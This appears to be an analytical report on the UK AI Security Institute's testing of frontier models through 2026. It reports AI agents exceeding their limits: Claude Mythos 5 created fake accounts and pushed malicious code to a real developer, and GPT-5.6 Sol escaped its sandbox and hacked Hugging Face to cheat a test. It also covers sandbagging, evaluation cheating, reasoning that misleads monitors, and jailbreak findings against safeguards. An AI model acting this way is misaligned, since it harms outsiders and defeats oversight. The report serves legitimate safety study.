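| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version tested by May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Digital Watch reports the GPT-5.5 result in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and Shah (2026) reports the results for the newer Mythos Preview in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, chance could explain a rise from three takeovers to six. But the newer version also completed a range that no model had finished before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

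AISI published less about the conditions of the April test. In its account, AISI does not say when it received Mythos Preview, how long it had to test the model, or whether Anthropic's safeguards were on. Before the announcement, AISI did test pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and another Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, for a different danger, the sabotage of safety research. A snapshot is a copy of a model at one point in its training.

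In that test, the models worked as research assistants inside an imaginary AI company, with opportunities to undermine safety work. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues found no case in which a model began sabotage unprompted. They then placed each model in the middle of a task that earlier actions had begun to undermine. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3%.

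Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the model on the day of the announcement. Anthropic wrote in the introduction that it had given the model to outside groups, "including government organizations", to test for risks from cyber attacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It said it had "incorporated the results" into its overall risk assessment. That passage does not mention AISI or identify anything that changed because of an outside test. When Anthropic explained its decision to restrict the model, it cited what it had found "in our testing", including previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

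AISI's evaluation therefore supports Anthropic's caution, but there is no public evidence that it prompted that caution. The evaluation was most clearly useful to people outside the company, who would otherwise have had to rely on Anthropic's own account of how dangerous its model was.

### GPT-6 Astra and the tests since

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model's system card contains much more about AISI's work than the introduction to Anthropic's system card does. It describes tests of whether the model stays within its instructions and how easily people can monitor it.

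AISI built a new evaluation for supply-chain attacks, which insert malicious code into software that other people will install. It did so after several models had attacked real open-source software projects, one of them during AISI's own testing in July. AISI gave Astra a hard cyber challenge in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system.

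In some runs, Astra wrote malicious code for an outside project that was not part of the challenge. It also invented identities and made helpful contributions to win the project developers' trust. AISI recorded this kind of behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly.

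The lower figure is encouraging because a clear instruction nearly eliminated the problem, but users often forget to forbid things that seem obviously wrong. Astra often asked for permission before acting, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated message. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it knew the message was automated.

OpenAI concluded overall that Astra was better aligned, meaning more likely to act as people intend, than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of OpenAI's tests, Sol attacked forbidden targets inside the test environment in 55% of runs, while Astra never did. But on 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true because the two tests encouraged misbehaviour in different ways. AISI's test revealed a weakness that readers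 would not expect from OpenAI's overall conclusion.

AISI also found that Astra had become better at the skills a model would need to hide its intentions. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of competition maths problems that take a person around 31 minutes. Sol could reach that success rate only on problems that take a person under four minutes. When AISI told Astra to follow a rule about how its chain of thought should look, it complied 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. A monitor that reads the chain of thought is less reliable if the model can reason without writing it out or can control what it writes.

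AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors. It could not complete its monitoring tests on agent tasks, and OpenAI reports that limited time reduced the depth of the analysis. AISI could study some of Astra's raw reasoning, but on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that the customer interface was supposed to provide were missing.

As of 25 November, AISI's list of publications included no pre-release test of a named model after the post on Astra. Its October posts cover other work, such as security changes to its own testing systems. AISI may have run tests that it has not published.

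### What a test cannot show

A test can prove that a model can do something dangerous, but finding nothing is weaker evidence that it can't, because a better test might have found the danger. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

More time and computing power can change the result of a test, and a criminal group or foreign state can spend months on a model after its release. Apollo Research, a company that also tested Astra before release, had three days, two of them with fast access to a version with a visible chain of thought. Apollo said the low rates of bad behaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model either way, partly because the testing period was so short. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears and how fast the whole field seems to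 be moving.

Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Apollo found that Astra mentioned this possibility in about half of samples when reasoning at maximum effort. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, an AI agent in one of its isolated test environments identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the human operators was.

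Both good and bad behaviour are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. A model that behaves well may do so only because it thinks someone is watching. Astra, which sometimes noticed mistakes in AISI's simulation, may have attacked the imaginary software project because it believed nobody could be hurt. AISI began further experiments to investigate this, and noted that models from other companies had acted against real targets after wrongly claiming that parts of their environment were simulated.

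A model could also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on a test. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the answers it had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. The results show that Astra can do this when instructed, not that it is inclined to, but they still weaken any assurance based on a low score.

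Cheating can inflate a model's score. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the flag through a mistake in the test's design may look better at hacking than it is, unless someone reads the transcript.

A model can also change after the test. The newer version of Mythos Preview had the same name as the one AISI tested in April, but it did better on both cyber ranges. Even if the model stays the same, a developer can give it new tools or build a new product around it. On 29 September, nearly four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added a section to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. AISI suggested in 2024 that testers should test a model again after significant changes like these, which would require access throughout the model's life.

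A company can use a model internally long before releasing it. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its own staff on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour internal review. OpenAI also used Astra internally before release, with monitoring and extra security. A test just before launch comes too late to prevent harm during this period of internal use, when an agent may already have access to the company's code and computers. AISI's simulated research tests address this danger, but they reduce it only if AISI gets the model early enough and the company acts on the results.

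### Which models has AISI tested?

The government will not list the models AISI tests or can access. In January 2026 an unnamed parliamentarian asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had received Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such models because of "commercial and security sensitivities", and added that AISI aims to publish results where possible (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

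The case for secrecy is strong while a model is unreleased. Confirming a test could reveal a company's plans to competitors, and details of a weakness could help an attacker. But these models were already public, and the question was only whether AISI had received them in time. A yes or no would reveal little about how to attack a model.

The answer might embarrass a company that had refused access, and fear of embarrassment might make companies less willing to cooperate with AISI, which depends on their goodwill. But the potential for embarrassment is also a reason to want the information, because public criticism is one of the few ways to press a company to keep a promise that has no legal force.

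AISI has tested more than 30 models, but its posts name only a handful that it tested before release. If AISI has not mentioned a model, it may have found nothing worth publishing, found something too sensitive to publish, or never received the model. The public cannot tell which unless the developer chooses to say.

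## What has the cooperation changed in the models?

Government testing has led OpenAI and Anthropic to strengthen the safeguards on some of their models, especially the safeguards meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. Both companies described this work on 12 September 2025. They gave specific weaknesses and repairs, but much less information about how far the repairs reduced the danger.

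### OpenAI's biological safeguards

In May 2025, AISI began trying to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on the customer's behalf, and the August release of the GPT-5 model. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works for many such requests, so it could help someone through every stage of a long project.

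AISI had much more access than a customer would, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors, the models that check conversations for misuse. OpenAI switched off parts of the system so that AISI could test the others separately, and stopped banning the testers' accounts. The teams met about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack it again.

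AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected the way it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its classifiers, the models that sort harmful text from harmless text. OpenAI also used a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitors. Some of the most useful findings came from testing the whole product. AISI found settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering any check, which tests of the model alone would probably have missed.

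OpenAI does not say how quickly it fixed the problems that AISI found. Its account gives a repair time only for two flaws that CAISI, the American institute, found in ChatGPT Agent. These could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but the attack relied partly on ordinary software flaws, which are often easier to fix than gaps in what a classifier has learned to recognise.

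OpenAI reports that by the end, AISI considered the full system substantially stronger. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but this took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. An ordinary user who triggered that many would probably lose their account. A safeguard like this can work without stopping every attack if the company notices the warnings and acts on them in time.

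### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its models for attempted jailbreaks. The institutes tested some of these before the release of Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and continued testing after release. Anthropic also gave them models with protection ranging from none to full, details of the safeguards' design, and a record of known weaknesses. They could see the score a classifier gave each attempt, so they could tell whether a change to an attack had brought them closer to success.

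Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists five kinds of finding:

| What the testers found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions could mislead early classifiers | Patched the weakness |
| A universal jailbreak could disguise harmful conversations | Restructured the safeguards to deal with the underlying problem |
| Classifiers missed some harmful requests in coded form | Improved detection |
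| Classifiers missed some harmful text inside harmless-looking material | Made targeted changes to its filters |
| An automated system could turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards in September 2025 |

The restructuring is the most significant change because, unlike a patch for the specific attack a tester found, a better design may also block related attacks that nobody has tried yet. The last finding shows that the work was unfinished when Anthropic published its account.

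Anthropic does not say how many weaknesses there were, how long any repair took, or which institute found which weakness, so AISI's share of the credit is unclear. The two governments have endorsed the companies' accounts without adding evidence of their own. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, attributed the improvements at both companies to CAISI's research and evaluations, which it said CAISI had completed in partnership with AISI. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from 13 September, confirms that the companies gave in-depth access and refers readers to the companies' posts for the details.

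### How many weaknesses has AISI found?

Official statements since then have included some numbers. Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities". In March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, Narayan told Parliament that AISI had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release. The performance report in DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 gives the number of models AISI had tested, but not the number of vulnerabilities found.

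Beaumont also gave a far larger figure of 62,000 vulnerabilities, from a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked AI agents in many different situations. In June 2026 Narayan said the same competition had found "tens of thousands", as Parallel Parliament records. The 62,000 figure probably counts successful attacks, many of which would have exploited the same flaw, so it isn't comparable with the dozen or so detailed reports that AISI sent to OpenAI. Neither Beaumont nor Narayan said how many of the 62,000 the developers had fixed.

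### How much harder are newer safeguards to defeat?

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. Both tests involved biological misuse. An expert defeated the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The newer system took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI estimated that this was about 40 times as much effort, and expected a novice to need far longer.

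The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement". The figure is accurate, but it compares only two systems, and the older one had failed to block a known attack. Fixing that one weakness could have accounted for much of the increase. Seven hours is also only about one working day for an expert.

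In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's attacks on safeguards, Davies (2025) gave other comparisons that show how uneven the protection was. He called time "a pretty rough metric".

| What AISI compared | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, tested on biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Different kinds of request to the same model | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
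| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

A company can therefore be right that a model's biological safeguards are strong even when users get other harmful answers from it. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Even within one category of misuse, a model might block some harmful requests and answer others without a jailbreak.

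AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Once past the safeguards, its testers got answers nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

Greater capability alone does little to make models harder to attack. In data from the Gray Swan competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attack. Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers. Outside testing can show a company where to invest, but a company that spends little on safeguards will probably stay vulnerable whatever AISI finds.

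Open-weight models remain especially hard to protect, because users can cheaply undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests and switch off any monitors. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that further training could remove the protection.

Better safeguards on a closed model may therefore mainly delay misuse. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability but criminals cannot yet use it cheaply and easily. The same report estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. On that estimate, even excellent safeguards on the leading models would delay some kinds of misuse by months rather than years.

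AISI planned regular editions of the report, but its list of posts had no second edition as of late November 2026. The list does include a February 2026 announcement of an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As such tools spread, the number of hours an expert needs to jailbreak a model becomes a less reliable guide to its safety. Davies had expected attacks to improve, since attackers had found more sophisticated methods each time defences improved.

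### What has the joint research produced?

AISI's research with developers has produced useful warnings and measurements, but few identifiable changes to models. In October 2025 AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a study of data poisoning, which is planting material in a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves in response to a particular cue. AISI said the results suggested that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. Beaumont called the study the largest of its kind. It gives every developer a reason to check its training data more carefully, but neither Beaumont nor AISI, in its summary, mentions a company that has changed its practice as a result.

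Research on monitoring models' written reasoning is closer to the companies' products. AISI worked on this with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic before it signed its research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an earlier joint paper that Isaac and Larter cite, describes such monitoring in its subtitle as "a new and fragile opportunity" for safety. In May 2026 AISI published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. In July, according to its list of posts, it shared early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally.

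AISI's work on emotional effects has mostly measured how people use chatbots. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, AISI found that 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. It also studied an online forum for users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with AI characters. During one outage, users posted more than 30 times as often as usual, and many described anxiety, poor sleep or other symptoms that resembled withdrawal. People who post on such a forum are likely to be more attached to the service than most users, so their posts are weak evidence of how common these symptoms are.

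A later paper may be of more practical use. In April 2026 AISI reported that how users phrase their messages affects a model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Users can change their phrasing themselves, and developers can test for the effect.

The research on work is at an earlier stage. Google DeepMind and AISI plan to simulate real jobs, have experts score the results, and use them to help predict effects on employment. In February 2026, AISI and the government's Future of Work Unit separately published a pilot study of how much AI increases productivity on common workplace tasks. As of late November, no title or summary in AISI's list of posts presented a result from the Google DeepMind partnership on emotions or work.

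The same list included no results yet from the Alignment Project, a grant programme that OpenAI contributes to. AISI announced the first projects only in February 2026, so it is too early to expect much. The programme could eventually matter more than any single fix, because better methods could help every developer.

### Would the companies have fixed these problems anyway?

It is reasonable to accept that government testers found real weaknesses and that the companies fixed many of them. Most of the evidence comes from companies that benefit from presenting the cooperation as a success, and they chose what to publish and when. But both companies described failures in their own safeguards, including one serious enough for Anthropic to redesign part of its system. They would have had little reason to invent these failures, and AISI endorsed the accounts.

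It is much harder to know whether the companies would have found the same weaknesses without AISI. OpenAI also put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns and worked with other outside testers. Anthropic runs public programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. Nobody has compared these models with similar ones that had all the other testing but no government help.

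AISI's 40-fold figure does not settle this, because AISI does not say whether it had helped to strengthen the newer system. AISI attributes the progress to better safety training, additional monitoring, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Its own tests contribute most directly to the last. Safeguards improved most against biological misuse, where AISI and the companies had worked closely together. AISI's help could explain that improvement, but so could a decision by the companies to spend more on biological safeguards.

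OpenAI noted that some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for real attackers to discover, because attackers could not read the monitors' reasoning or avoid being banned, as AISI could. Fixing these failures still helps, especially if inside information later leaks, but their number overstates the immediate danger to the public.

AISI could provide better evidence without revealing how its attacks work. It could test the same system before and after a set of repairs and publish the results of both tests. It could also publish how many of its findings each company had fixed, rejected or left open. In ordinary cyber security, researchers often publish a flaw once the supplier has fixed it. In September 2025 AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security agency, published a post on how far such approaches could work for AI safeguards.

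Figures on unresolved findings would be particularly useful because AISI cannot require a company to fix anything. OpenAI says it "triaged" AISI's reports, meaning it assessed them and decided which to deal with first. It says some reports led to each kind of repair, but it does not say that it fixed every weakness.

### Has AISI's testing delayed or changed a release?

AISI's work has changed the safeguards that companies release with their models. OpenAI strengthened its biological safeguards in the months before it released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and Anthropic used the institutes' findings to improve its classifiers before and after release. There is less evidence that AISI has affected whether, when or to whom a company releases a model.

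The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that AISI's work helps companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions", but gives no example. The published accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and ministers do not identify any model that a company delayed, restricted or withheld because of AISI's findings. Anthropic did restrict Claude Mythos Preview, but cited its own tests to explain the decision.

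Some launches may have been delayed without the public knowing. During weekly meetings, a company could decide to postpone a launch by a few days to fix a problem, and it would have commercial reasons to keep the original date secret. But a company that had delayed a model on AISI's advice could cite the delay to show that it takes safety seriously. Ministers would have an even stronger reason to mention it, because it would be strong evidence that voluntary cooperation works. That neither has done so suggests, but does not prove, that such delays are rare or have never happened.

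AISI can also help after a release, because a company can keep improving a closed model's safeguards while people use it. OpenAI deliberately did not tie its work with AISI to a single launch. But as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out in September 2026, a later review cannot change the safeguards a model launches with. Users could already have exploited any weakness that AISI finds at that stage.

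## What happened when an AISI test reached real people?

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests tried to trick real software developers into accepting malicious code. Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic had deployed in June, did nearly all of this. A developer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But the agents were running on a British government body's computers, and the people they targeted were not involved in the test.

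### The test and the attack

AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two, for a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the incident was possible because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed these instructions.

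In some runs, the instructions also mistakenly forbade the intended route to the hidden flag, which made it very hard, perhaps impossible, for the agent to succeed within the rules, as Constantin reported in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026). The mistake doesn't fully explain what followed, since AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in some runs with correct instructions.

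In the worst case, Mythos 5 ran out of permitted approaches and noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It looked for a project that the machine might be downloading software from and chose one whose developers had no link to AISI. It got past GitHub's sign-up checks and proposed a change containing malicious code. Then it created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, to accept it. When somebody challenged the change in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

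The model also sent real people messages and files, some of which were harmful, and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants to follow. One agent left public notes on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in one of its 35 runs, and five other models took none in their 44 runs. Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine runs, which matches the nine out of 43 that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports.

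Nine out of 43 is about 21%, but this rate is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do the same elsewhere, because some of the instructions were faulty and the runs were not independent. Later agents could build on what earlier ones had left behind.

### How AISI found and stopped it

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code on GitHub. Within about an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to the most capable models.

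The response was fast, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test in real time, and it caught the agent only because of how the agent had hidden its traffic. Outsiders had to protect themselves, the maintainer by rejecting the code and a member of the public, who suspected it was malicious, by opening it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

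AISI told GitHub before going public. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties and published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. It has since scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

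AISI said the model configurations it tested were not commercially available. But iTnews pointed out that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the classifiers built into its general-release model, Fable 5.

### AISI's replay

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. The main puzzle was why Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to believe they were, a confusing test would mostly explain the incident.

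In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI how the model responded to evidence that its actions reached a real person. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed language that wrongly described people as simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with another model simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

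After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept preparing or carrying out the attack, and it did so in all 25 runs with all 16 additions, which gave evidence that a person would be hurt. When the researchers then added a section to the summary that said "DO NOT ATTACK", the model stopped in most runs but still continued in 3 of 25.

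Mythos 5 often justified itself with bad arguments. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the date was correct. The researchers identified 15 types of bad argument, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that would allow the model to finish its task. Less capable Claude models made such arguments less often, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

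Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for completing tasks whether or not its reasoning was sound, though their evidence for this is indirect. Whatever the cause, such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

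### How other models behaved

AISI ran the same replay on other models. Of the seven in its main comparison, only Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The other six, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. This mismatch between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in three Claude models and slight at most in OpenAI's models.

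AISI also built 100 simulated cyber challenges to see whether the behaviour occurred beyond this one case. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it did not try.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
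| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

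GPT-5.5's zero is less impressive than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 stopped mainly at practical obstacles, and it may go further once it is skilled enough to overcome them. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since three-quarters of its runs ended early at its text limit. Astra's 32% is much higher than the 12% in OpenAI's system card, which comes from a different set of runs. In 89% of runs, Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

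AISI advises testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said this in July, when the people involved were real. OpenAI has also reported that models raised the idea of being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, while doing real work.

### Where Anthropic's account agrees and differs

Anthropic agrees with AISI on the basic facts, including the number of runs, the open internet access and the missing safeguards. On the day AISI disclosed the incident, the company said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October it spoke more directly about its own model, calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

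Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer Claude models attacked much less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why, and gives better training and greater awareness of being tested as the two possible explanations. AISI says it cannot confidently credit better training. The newer Claude models considered that they might be in a test of their alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

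AISI's caution seems right, because the size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. In an Anthropic assessment that eWeek reported in September, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered an attack. Both results show progress, but a company deciding whether to trust Mythos 5.1 with a long task would draw very different conclusions from them.

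### The escape at OpenAI

Earlier the same month, OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment, which AISI's agents did not do. According to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a cyber test. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI and Hugging Face attributed it to GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The attack did more damage than AISI's incident because it reached another company's live systems, but in both cases agents deceived or attacked outsiders to pass a test.

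AISI's agents still had access to the internet when they began targeting real people on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July also prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber tests, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems.

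### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming them. It would control internet access more tightly, requiring staff to justify it for each test. It would monitor tests as they ran and be able to block out-of-bounds actions. It would also design tests assuming that a model may ignore their limits, and add checks that the intended solution works. AISI said on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it had made these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most testing.

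AISI could still test GPT-6 Astra on a simulated internet during the pause, so some of its work with developers continued. Simulation is much safer, but Astra's frequent remarks about fabricated results show its drawback. Giving a model closely monitored access to selected parts of the real internet may be more informative, but it leaves some risk to outsiders.

### Who is responsible when a government test goes wrong?

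A government tester is responsible for how its tests affect people who never agreed to take part. AISI was too generous to itself when it called the test "a controlled evaluation" and said its own procedures had found the behaviour. It did detect the traffic, but its agents had by then been contacting strangers for up to three days, and the maintainer stopped the malicious code by refusing it. AISI deserves credit for publishing its mistakes within a week, in more detail than many companies would.

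AISI then had to investigate an incident that it had helped to cause, alongside Anthropic, whose model had also played a part. The two agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts and a larger group could read redacted ones. AISI could see Mythos 5's chain of thought, but it lacked the training details needed to establish why the model reasoned as it did. It depends on Anthropic for those details, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in showing that its newer models are better. Both organisations can still be honest, and Anthropic's October verdict was hardly flattering to the company. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

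The incident made testing harder for both sides for a while. While AISI rebuilt its security, Anthropic paused some external cyber tests and tightened its own containment, according to eWeek.

No AI law determined who had to report the incident, to whom or how quickly. Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each chose their own timetable. The Record reported that the disclosures raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. Those who want compulsory incident reporting would have to decide whether it should cover public testers such as AISI as well as companies.

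In her House of Commons letter to Narayan on 4 September, Onwurah asked whether reporting requirements were adequate, what the OpenAI incident meant for the UK's safety framework, how confident the government was in developers' own tests, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough or ministers were considering new legal requirements. She asked for a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it. Her questions concerned OpenAI and the other developers but not AISI's incident, although AISI had disclosed it a month earlier and answers to ministers for its conduct.

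## What happens when a company or the US government withholds a model?

Five days after Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough, news broke that Anthropic had released a major model without first giving it to AISI. Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Because AISI could not insist on access and Britain could not overrule the US government, ministers had to persuade the US government to change its mind, which it did in October.

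### How Washington gained a say over access

The US government had spent the spring and summer securing its own early access to frontier models. In May, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These agreements did not reduce AISI's access. The two institutes had already agreed to test models together and share access to them, as AISI announced when both were still called AI Safety Institutes.

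Under an executive order issued in June, developers give the US government a "voluntary" preview of a model before any other "trusted partner" sees it, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI. The threshold for which models the order covers is classified, so an outsider can't tell from the order when the preview applies.

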